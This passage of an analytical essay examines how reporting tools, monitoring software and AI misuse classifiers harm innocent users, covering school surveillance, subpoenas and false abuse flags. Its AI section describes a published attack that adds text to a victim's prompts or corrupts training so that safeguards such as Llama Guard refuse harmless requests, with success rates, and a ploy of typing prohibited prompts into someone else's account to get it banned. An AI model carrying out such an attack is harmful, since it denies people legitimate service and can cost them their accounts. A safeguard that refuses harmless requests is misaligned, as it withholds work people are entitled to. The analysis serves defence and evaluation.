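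The FTC's complaint site collects complaints about images that platforms failed to remove and about platforms with no removal process. These complaints will not show how many lawful images platforms removed, so the government could enforce the Act vigorously for years without learning whether people abuse it.

A law that allowed counter-notices could still require platforms to hide an image within 48 hours. The platform could tell the person who posted it and let them object, without disclosing anything about the person who complained, and restore the image only after a review. Some victims would still face a dispute, since an abuser can falsely claim that the victim consented, and Congress would have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

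### Telling the target and pausing the penalty

Notifying the target is the easiest practical measure, and every other form of recourse depends on it. The copyright system and the Digital Services Act both require it. Orrick recommends that platforms also notify the poster under the Take It Down Act, although the Act does not require it. Notice can sometimes come before removal. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* lets complainants choose a seven-day delay, during which the uploader can act first. Such a delay is reasonable for borrowed music but unacceptable for an intimate image or a home address.

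Pausing a penalty during an appeal can help even when the disputed post has to stay down. If YouTube had removed Channel 781's fifteen clips but left the channel open, the journalists could have kept covering the election. A platform can also wait to count a strike until the user has had a chance to object, so that a burst of false reports doesn't close an account before anyone has reviewed any of them.

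Guilty users, such as scammers, would appeal too, because even a weak appeal would keep their accounts open. Platforms could exclude the most dangerous accusations, such as child abuse or credible threats, but attackers would then choose those categories. A better rule might keep accounts open during an appeal only if they are established and have few earlier violations, and have a person quickly review any case too dangerous to leave open. This would help many journalists and small businesses, but people who have new accounts or have already lost several unfair decisions would remain exposed.

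### Could penalties silence real victims?

The main objection to punishing false reporters is that it may discourage honest people from reporting. A person under attack is often upset, may not know the rules and cannot be sure that a reviewer will agree with them. If a rejected report can count against them, they may think it safer not to report at all.

Some evidence supports this fear, but little of it directly concerns penalties. Elizabeth Ballou, a writer who had reported harassment campaigns on Twitter, told PEN America that when she began to hear less often that her reports had succeeded, she wondered whether the company had marked her as a "low-quality reporter" or a spammer. PEN America also cites a 2020 survey in which 24% of minors who had chosen not to seek help after a potentially harmful experience online worried that their report would not be anonymous. This is a fear of exposure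 rather than punishment, and it is sometimes justified. When the researcher Renée DiResta sent Twitter a copyright complaint about harassers using photographs of her baby, the company gave the harassers her private information.

None of this shows how many people would stop reporting if platforms introduced sanctions. To find out, a platform could compare genuine reports before and after adding a warning, or show the warning to only some users. It would have to count accurate reports separately, because a fall in the total might mean only that false reporters had given up.

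People who report honestly can also appear to be abusing the reporting system. Kristiana de Leon, a city council member in Washington state, told PEN America's researchers that she sometimes reported the same Facebook post several times because the form let her choose only one category per report. A crude filter might have treated her repeated reports as spam.

Penalizing people for rejected reports is especially unfair to those who receive a lot of abuse, because they have more to report. Suppose reviewers reject half of a victim's honest reports, more or less at random, and the platform suspends anyone after five rejections in a row. A victim who sends five reports has about a 3% chance of suspension, while one who sends 100 has about an 81% chance.

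Sanctions are safer when they depend on evidence of deceit, such as a forged document, a stolen identity or instructions to report a list of targets. A mistaken report should at most reduce the weight given to the sender's later reports, and the sender needs a warning and a way to appeal. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act comes close, since it requires a warning and stops the processing of notices without closing the sender's account. But a platform that ignored all reports from someone whose reporting was suspended could miss a real threat against them, so platforms would be wise to keep an emergency channel open.

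### Testing a reporting tool against its abusers

Companies often test new software for bugs and security holes. In abusability testing, testers look for harm that someone can do with a feature that works exactly as its designers intended. They use the report button as a stalker, a business rival or a government's supporters might.

The company could test a new reporting tool by creating innocent accounts and asking a separate team to get them suspended. Some testers would use new accounts and others old ones with good records. They would try single reports, coordinated reports, forged evidence and the most serious report categories. The company would measure how many innocent accounts it penalised, how long each took to recover and what the testers learned about their targets. It should also test the tool with genuine victims' reports, to check that it doesn't reject most of those as well.

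Twitter could have found several weaknesses this way before it announced its private image rule in 2021. A tester could have searched for old protest photographs and reported them, as far-right activists did the day after the announcement. Someone playing a harasser would have noticed WAM!'s accidental disclosure of reporters' contact details as soon as they read the automatic message.

PEN America wants platforms to let victims report many abusive accounts at once. It acknowledges that attackers could use this feature for mass reporting, and it recommends risk assessment and user testing. Among other things, it suggests offering the feature only when software detects a wave of harassment. A good tester would check whether an attacker could stage such a wave by having friendly accounts send the attacker abuse, and then use the feature to report an innocent person who had joined the conversation.

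A system that passes a test may still be vulnerable to false reports. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar false reports could succeed. Attackers also invent methods that testers didn't think of, so a company has to repeat the test after launch, using false reports uncovered through appeals.

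These tests matter more as platforms rely more on their users. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* notes that Meta has significantly scaled back its automated moderation in favour of user reports. As a result, software may wrongly remove fewer people's posts, but both victims and those who want to target them with false reports will depend more on the report button.

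## How does data collected to protect people become a means of watching them?

A platform can reject every false report and still harm its users through the data it holds about them. The company may find a new use for the data, a government may demand it, an employee may look it up, or someone close to the user may already have access to it. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with another. For example, fighting every government demand doesn't protect a woman whose husband has access to her data because he set up her phone.

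### A phone number given for security

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. The company used these details to reset passwords, unlock accounts after suspicious activity and send login codes. According to the FTC, it also let advertisers use them to target specific people. An advertiser could supply phone numbers and email addresses from its own records or a data broker, and Twitter matched them with its users' details.

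Between 2014 and 2019, more than 140 million people gave Twitter their contact details without knowing that the company would also use them for advertising. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a penalty of $150 million, a little over a dollar per person. In an apology quoted by The Record, it said only that it "may have" used the details for advertising until September 2019. Koops's description of function creep as imperceptible fits this case well, because login codes kept arriving as usual and users had no reason to suspect anything.

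Unwanted advertising does less harm than losing an account. A more serious risk is that people who hear about such a case will refuse to give a phone number next time, leaving their accounts less secure. The settlement required Twitter to offer login methods that don't need a phone number, such as authentication apps and security keys. This is a better safeguard than another promise, because a 2011 FTC order had already forbidden Twitter to mislead users about privacy.

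### Subpoenas for critics' names

A phone number can also reveal who runs an anonymous account. Since 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sought the identities of people who criticise or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its deportation agency. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in The New York Times that within a few months Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord had received hundreds of these demands for names, email addresses and phone numbers, and that all but Discord had complied with some. Companies collect some of this data to run accounts, but a user who gives a phone number for security can't withhold it when the company answers a subpoena.

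Most of the early demands were administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without a judge's approval. A company that receives one can refuse, and the agency must then ask a court to enforce it. Some companies told the affected users and gave them 10 to 14 days to challenge the demand in court.

In September 2025, DHS subpoenaed Meta to find out who ran Montco Community Watch, whose accounts told about 10,000 followers where ICE agents were operating in a Pennsylvania county. Meta notified the owner three weeks later, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the subpoena. At a hearing in January 2026, a government lawyer argued that DHS could investigate threats and impediments to its officers. DHS withdrew the subpoena two days later. It had already withdrawn another about Instagram accounts that posted about raids in Los Angeles, according to the ACLU of Northern California's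 *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users*.

Withdrawing a subpoena protects the users in that case but prevents a ruling that could protect others. Steve Loney, the ACLU lawyer who represented some of these users, said this lets DHS continue while "the pressure is on the end user" to sue. Even a successful challenge may come too late to spare someone a frightening experience. The ACLU of Pennsylvania describes a man who emailed a government official, soon learned from Google that DHS had subpoenaed his data, and had federal agents knock on his door a few weeks later.

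EFF has collected the known DHS subpoenas to technology companies since 2025. The outcomes varied widely:

| Whose data DHS wanted | Company | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest | Google | Google disclosed data after five weeks |
| Voices of Racial Justice, a Minnesota organisation | PayPal/Venmo | The company disclosed data after 13 days |
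| Georgia Fort, a Minnesota journalist, and others | T-Mobile | T-Mobile disclosed data the same day |
| Ten YouTube accounts that reported on a protest at a church | Google | Google objected |
| A user who posted an ICE officer's address information | X | DHS withdrew the subpoena, and a grand jury subpoena replaced it |

The full list probably makes resistance look more successful than it is. A subpoena usually becomes public only when a user challenges it or a company reports it, so cases where a company quietly complies rarely come to light. As with demands for AI chats, notice matters because people can't challenge a subpoena they don't know about. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that DHS has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas since January 2025, but that figure is not limited to demands about critics.

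The government has a legitimate interest in some of these cases. EFF notes that the officer's address information was already public, but spreading it can still endanger someone, which is why platforms forbid it. A judge who had to approve each demand could distinguish such a case from one in which the user had only insulted the agency.

As users and companies began to resist, the government turned to grand jury subpoenas. Prosecutors use these to gather evidence before anyone is charged, generally without a judge's oversight, and secrecy rules make them harder to fight. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*, a former prosecutor recalls only one individual trying to quash such a subpoena in her 37 years in the job, and that attempt failed.

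The Intercept (2026) reported that ICE agents had tried for more than a month to identify a Reddit user, at first with a summons based on a law about imports and tariffs. The user's lawyers challenged the summons and the government withdrew it. The next day a grand jury subpoena demanded the same information and more, according to Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). In June 2026 Judge James Boasberg refused to quash the subpoena. The case is on appeal, and *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a brief that EFF, the ACLU and others have filed in support of the user.

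Reddit has had more success by objecting on its users' behalf. In the first half of 2026 it resisted four grand jury subpoenas about posts on ICE, and prosecutors either withdrew them or did not pursue the data. But a year earlier it disclosed data for 82% of 1,179 law enforcement requests worldwide, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. Many of those requests presumably concerned ordinary crimes.

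Four users filed a class action in November 2026 that may lead to a broader ruling. ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) connects at least 35 subpoenas to a single inquiry, which prosecutors call "Investigation 18". One of the four users had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting. Boasberg will hear arguments on January 6, 2027, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

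### An employee with access

Governments can also avoid a company's legal review by bribing an employee. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. His job gave him a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data, as Collins explains on SCOTUSblog.

In December 2014 a Saudi official gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later valued at $42,000. After receiving the watch, he began looking up private information about several accounts, including that of an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official also sent $200,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*).

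In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought one false-invoice charge against a convicted Saudi spy in Seattle, where he lived, rather than in California (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The ruling did not concern whether he had passed on dissidents' data.

The Justice Department also charged a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, and an alleged go-between, both thought to be in Saudi Arabia. The National Interest's *Twitter Employee Busted for Spying on Dissidents for Saudi Arabia* says the three men accessed about 6,000 accounts. Saudi authorities had previously asked Twitter for emergency disclosure of data on 33 of those accounts. An employee could give them the data even if Twitter refused the requests.

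Companies can restrict tools that show users' personal data to the few employees who need them, record every search, and question anyone who repeatedly looks up the same account. A partnerships manager, for example, rarely needs a critic's phone number. The FTC's 2022 settlement over phone numbers required Twitter to limit employees' access to personal data, more than seven years after the Saudi official gave Abouammo the watch.

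### A partner with the password

An abusive partner often needs no special tool to monitor a victim. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues spoke with 89 people, including survivors of partner abuse and professionals who help them. Many of the abusers had used ordinary screens and menus, which they could reach because they knew the victim's password, could guess the security questions, or owned the phone and paid for the plan. Most security systems are designed to keep strangers out, so they offer little protection against someone who logs in correctly.

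Family-tracking apps make it easier to spy on a partner. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues identified hundreds of apps that an abuser could use. A minority were openly sold as spyware. Most had a legitimate purpose, such as keeping children safe or finding a stolen phone, but worked just as well for spying. Antivirus programs did not flag these dual-use apps as a threat, and some developers used their advertisements or customer support to encourage spying on partners.

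These studies show how the abuse works, but not how many users of family-tracking apps commit it. Sam Havron and colleagues later tested a computer security clinic with 44 survivors in New York. The advisers found a likely problem in about half the cases. These problems included possible spyware, compromised accounts and family-sharing settings that exposed the survivor's data. People who attend such a clinic already have reason to worry, so the rate among all phone users must be far lower.

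Turning off the tracking is not always safe, because the abuser may notice and react violently. A survivor may also need time first to gather evidence or find somewhere to go. An app that regularly reminds people who can see their location would protect adults from secret tracking, and it would make little difference to most parents if their children already know about the tracking.

### Software that watches schoolchildren

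School monitoring software combines several of these dangers. A company collects the data, school staff read it, police may act on it, and parents may learn things that their child wanted to keep private. There are no up-to-date public figures on how common the software is, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing a school district for information about its monitoring, cites an estimate that such systems cover nearly half of American schoolchildren.

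Gaggle, one of the largest providers of student-monitoring software, covers about six million students in 1,500 districts. An investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, published in March 2025 by The Hechinger Report, describes how the software works. It scans what students write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think it may be serious, the company alerts the school. In cases of imminent danger, it phones the school and may ask the police to check on the student if nobody answers.

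In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the total, were the subject of an alert in one year. Some had written about suicide, abuse or eating disorders. Others had written an essay about consent or a short story with mild violence.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle deleted pictures from a photography class because it had detected nudity, but the students' backups showed there was none. Another student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Officials did not dismiss the remaining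 alerts, roughly 400, and the false-alarm rate may differ in other districts.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a short talk with a counsellor, but far more if the police become involved. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

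Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. As a result, software sold for early intervention led to criminal cases, though the software itself had not changed.

In Polk County, Florida, officers said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. State law allows the authorities to require a psychiatric examination of people who may endanger themselves or others. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures do not show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember such an examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

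Alerts can also reveal a student's sexuality or gender identity. The Vancouver records include at least six students whose writing may have outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another student had confided something in an assignment after a teacher promised confidentiality, not knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The Durham board stopped using it in 2023.

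Reporters learned about the Vancouver students because the district accidentally gave them the records. They had asked what kinds of content set off alerts, and the district's reply included links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. Anyone with a link could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then because school staff often receive urgent alerts on their phones at night. Speed may well matter in such a case, but a shorter period or a one-time code would expose less. Stored identity documents can also leak, though a leaked diary can embarrass a student for longer than a leaked passport copy.

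Students and parents often have little say. Newsday reports that parents said schools had not mentioned the software or had buried the information in long forms, and that some schools refuse to let families opt out. Nine current and former students in Lawrence sued their district in August 2025, alleging that its use of Gaggle to monitor them violated their privacy and press freedom. The district had agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students say it never did. It has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, and a judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees for mishandling the students' requests for records (Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The trial is due in January 2027.

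### Do the alerts save lives?

Schools have a serious case for monitoring students. Staff in Vancouver told reporters that alerts from monitoring software had helped them reach students who might otherwise have struggled alone, and Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years, or about $5 per student per year. That would employ roughly one extra counsellor for some 22,000 students, and one counsellor could not read everything they write at night. If the software prevents even a few deaths, many parents would accept a large number of false alarms.

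The companies claim to have saved far more than a few lives. In its *2025 Student Safety Report*, Gaggle says it has saved 7,993 students' lives since 2019, or roughly 1,300 a year. That is hard to believe, because about 7 in 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 420 of six million students would die by suicide annually. For Gaggle's figure to be right, suicide in its schools would have to be at least three times as common without the software as it is among American teenagers. The company may be counting every student who seemed to be in danger when someone intervened, although most people who consider suicide do not die by it.

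Results from individual districts offer some hope, but the number of suicides in each is small. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that Neosho, Missouri, had about two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, a rival product, and that the number then fell to zero. A district that averages two a year would have none in about one year out of seven by chance. Several such years in a row would be much less likely, but a district may buy software and hire counsellors after an unusually bad period, when the number would probably have fallen anyway.

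*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* provides better evidence. It compares 65 counties that used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, after adjustment for demographic and regional differences. The difference-in-differences method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the software. It could be wrong because counties that bought Beacon may also have spent more on mental health, or the pandemic may have affected them differently.

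The size of the difference is another reason for caution. If only half of the young people in those counties attended schools with Beacon, the software would have had to cut suicides among them by over 50% to produce a 26.4% fall overall. The study says its causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, nevertheless says the findings "strongly suggest" such tools may play a meaningful role in prevention.

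The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found only "scant evidence" of the software's benefits or risks in 2023. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, said that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert, according to K-12 Dive. That would at least show how many received help and how many met a police officer. To find out whether the software saves lives, researchers could introduce it in randomly chosen districts first and compare them with districts still waiting. Because suicide is rare, such a trial would need millions of students, but the software already covers that many.

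### The father who photographed his son

A single mistake by an automated protection system can also expose the rest of a person's data. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. His young son's genital area was painfully swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child abuse material.

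Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. He explained the medical problem in an appeal, which Google rejected. Google's report had also reached the San Francisco police, who obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

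Mark sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore his account. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures, and that they had later found another troubling video, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed an innocent family moment. Hill also found a father in Texas who didn't get his account back even though police had cleared him after a similar report.

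Nobody set out to hurt Mark, so this was a false positive rather than deliberate abuse. The police had to decide whether to pursue a crime, while Google had to decide whether to keep a customer, and no rule obliged Google to accept the police's conclusion. A company may sometimes have good reason to close an account even when the police lack the evidence to prosecute. But Mark could offer a medical explanation and the findings of an officer who had searched his account, and it is hard to imagine what more an innocent user could provide.

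### Self-censorship

People who know about such cases may stop writing or searching for things that could be misunderstood. After she learned about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. *Beyond the Classroom*, a law journal article, cites research in which over half of monitored students said they held back their true thoughts online. These answers reflect what students believe about their own behaviour, and some students might be just as careful on any school-owned computer.

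Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney estimated a trend from the earlier months and found both a sudden drop in views and a change in the trend afterwards. Views fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and did not recover during the period he studied. Less sensitive articles did not show the same fall.

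The study can't establish that fear of surveillance caused all of this. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic shortly before the disclosures. Page views also don't show who the readers were, where they lived, or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere. Looking up depression on a school laptop is also very different from reading about al-Qaeda after a spying scandal.

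An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, also published in 2016, avoids some of these problems. She reminded randomly chosen participants that the government might be monitoring them online, then showed everyone a Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State. The reminder made many participants who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to express it. But participants only said what they would do, and the effect depended partly on whether they thought surveillance was justified.

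The Vancouver counsellor who praised the monitoring software Gaggle for catching signs of suicide and self-harm also said that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. If they do, a school may lose sight of the children it wants to find. But according to a former superintendent, a middle school student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used monitored messages to ask for help, knowing that a member of staff was reading them.

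## Can an AI misuse classifier be made to punish an innocent user?

Gaggle's alerts and Google's report on Mark began with software that scanned private files for signs of danger. AI companies run misuse classifiers on users' messages and uploads and on the model's answers. Someone who can make an innocent person's requests look dangerous can get those requests refused, and might get the person's account banned. Other users face the same penalties without any attacker, because their work resembles misuse or because the software makes more mistakes in their language.

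### From a score to a ban

A company sets a threshold and acts on items the classifier scores above it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of these safeguards, distinguishes checks that run before a prompt reaches the model, while the model is working, and after it has answered. A check may cover a single prompt or the whole conversation.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes several such checks in one product. A classifier can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, checks the text and pictures going in and the finished image before the user sees it. For possible biological misuse, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards, using software and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. An innocent user can therefore lose their account through a mistake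 in this later review, whereas a mistaken refusal by the classifier blocks a single picture.

OpenAI suggests that developers who build their own products use the scores from its free moderation tool to filter content, send requests to a reviewer, or act against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged material. A developer could add up the flags on each account, so that several doubtful requests count more heavily than a single one.

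People can also report content to AI companies, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions user reports alongside the company's own detection systems. False reports are probably a smaller danger here than on social networks, because chatbot conversations are normally private and an enemy can't see anything to report. Genuine reports may also achieve little. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the campaign group CCDH describes using the account of an invented 13-year-old girl to report harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's European form. It received one response to 20 reports, though OpenAI may have acted on some of the others without replying.

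### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 95 | 5 |
| Innocent | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, are correct. This is Bayes' rule again. Innocent conversations outnumber misuse by almost 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a very small share of them produces more flags than all the misuse does.

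*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of violations that the classifier catches. This classifier has a recall of 95% but a precision of only 9%, so a company that banned every flagged user would mostly be banning innocent people.

Human review helps, but perhaps less than hoped. If reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, they uphold flags on about 90 cases of misuse and 50 innocent conversations, so more than a third of the upheld flags are still wrong. This calculation assumes that reviewers and software make mistakes independently, but a picture or phrase that misleads one may well mislead the other. For example, Google's reviewers saw no rash in Mark's photographs of his son.

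Wang and colleagues complain that evaluations of safeguards concentrate on how many attacks they stop and often overlook how many harmless requests they block. For example, in one test of its image system, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and got 3,112 images, of which 685 broke its rules. The safeguards caught 658 of those, and OpenAI reported a "safe output" rate of 99.1%. But an innocent picture counts as safe output whether or not the safeguards would have blocked it, so a system that blocked every picture would score 100%. OpenAI did measure precision for its biological safeguard, but says only that it was comparable to that of its text systems.

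OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, accounts for wrong flags by reporting F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The scores range from about 76% to 83% for six models on two public collections of text. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 80% would mean that one flag in five was wrong and that the model missed one violation in five. A larger share of flags would be wrong in everyday use if harmful text is much rarer there than in the test collections.

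### Precision in a test and in use

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a document on how a model was built and tested) for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. According to ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, no developer had previously published a model card for this kind of classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

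Hash matching finds only known abuse images, so companies need a classifier to find new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

ROOST notes that OpenAI's model card explains why a classifier's precision on a test set can be very different from its precision on real traffic. On a test set of 1,000 misuse conversations and 1,000 innocent ones, the classifier in the example above would flag 950 of the misuse conversations and one of the innocent ones. Its precision would be 99.9% on that test set but 9% in use.

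OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right.

That is a real improvement, but it also implies that nearly half of the old tool's flags were wrong, and possibly far more. For every 1,000 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 520 and find about as many abusive images, so at most about 520 of the original 1,000 could have been abusive.

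Two companies that tried the classifier early reported very different results, but the results are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A company can confirm a violation without banning anyone, and the two companies may have used different thresholds and had different customers.

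OpenAI handles the remaining errors partly by requiring any organisation that wants the classifier to have people who can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. It has also introduced a milder first penalty in ChatGPT for people who appear to be seeking abuse material. ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. An innocent user can put up with a day's pause, but someone who is flagged once for a harmless reason may well be flagged again, and could then face the heavier penalties.

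### Making a safeguard refuse harmless requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies attacks that make a safeguard refuse someone else's harmless requests. Most research on attacking safeguards is instead about getting dangerous requests past them. The paper tests the attack on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

The study covers four kinds of attacker. Two can add text to the victim's requests, one can corrupt the model's training, and one can do both. The table gives the highest share of harmless requests that each attack blocked on some of the systems tested.

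| What the attacker can do | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Add text to the victim's requests and inspect the safeguard's internal parameters | Over 97% on Llama Guard 3 |
| Add text to the victim's requests and see only the system's replies | 87% on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5, under 16% on GPT-4o |
| Train the model on corrupted examples | 57% on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o |
| Train the model on corrupted examples and add a trigger phrase to the victim's requests | 78% on GPT-3.5, 12.5% on GPT-4o |

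Llama Guard 3 is a publicly downloadable model from Meta that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Adding about 30 characters to requests was enough to get over 97% of them blocked. The added text contained no clear harmful instruction, so a person who saw it might not recognise it as the cause.

The attacker also has to get that text into the victim's requests, which is the main obstacle. Many apps add a standard template to whatever the user types. An attacker could alter the template by breaking into the app, or trick the user into installing a malicious one. Anyone who can tamper with a victim's software can usually do worse than cause refusals, such as steal files. An attacker might still prefer this attack because it is hard to notice, since a user whose requests keep failing is likely to blame the AI company.

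The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 caused the closely related Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to refuse only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step protects a model, but that explanation is doubtful here because GPT-4o normally answers without a long chain of reasoning. The comparison is also uneven because Llama Guard is a separate classifier, whereas the GPT-4o test counted the chatbot's own refusals. The result therefore doesn't show how OpenAI's separate classifiers, including any that contribute to bans, would have performed.

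The study dates from April 2025, and the OpenAI models in it are now several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But newer safeguards are not necessarily harder to attack, since Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard.

Two existing defences did more harm than good. They cut the attack's success rate to about 40% at best, but with them in place the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe ones. In the example of a million conversations, that would mean flagging about 100,000 innocent conversations to catch fewer than 30 cases of misuse. Zhang and colleagues also recommend the simpler step of inspecting the template when an unusual number of requests fail. An AI company could help by watching for customers whose requests are suddenly refused much more often and whose refused requests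 all contain the same odd phrase.

### From a refused request to a banned account

Zhang and colleagues measured refusals but did not test whether the attack could get an account banned. That would depend on what the company does with the flags. If software bans any account with enough flags, a victim whose every request triggers one could lose the account quickly. A reviewer who read the conversations would see ordinary questions about homework or code, each with the same strange words attached.

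A person who can send requests through someone else's account may be able to get the owner punished without any technical trick. An abusive partner who knows the victim's password could type prohibited prompts into the victim's chatbot. Businesses are exposed too, since OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns developers that one user's misuse can disrupt access for a whole organisation. A customer with a grudge could exploit this by sending prohibited requests through a small company's app. OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code the developer attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell the app's users apart and act against only one of them.

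A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because the prompts really are prohibited and the only mistake is about who wrote them. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a sudden change in what the account is used for.

It is hard to know how often anyone has got another person's AI account banned this way. Anthropic publishes the total number of bans and successful appeals, but does not separate sabotage from other causes. A victim may also struggle to prove that someone else typed the prompts.

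In one case, OpenAI has admitted that wrongful bans were its own fault. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, an OpenAI support representative wrote that a "known issue" had caused the company to deactivate some accounts incorrectly. A user in the thread complained that OpenAI was still denying appeals without explanation. Another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, concerns a mass suspension in mid-2026. A representative told a user who was still locked out that OpenAI might have processed the appeal before it rolled out the broader fix. An appeal is of little use if the reviewer relies on the same faulty information that led to the ban.

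### People whose work looks like misuse

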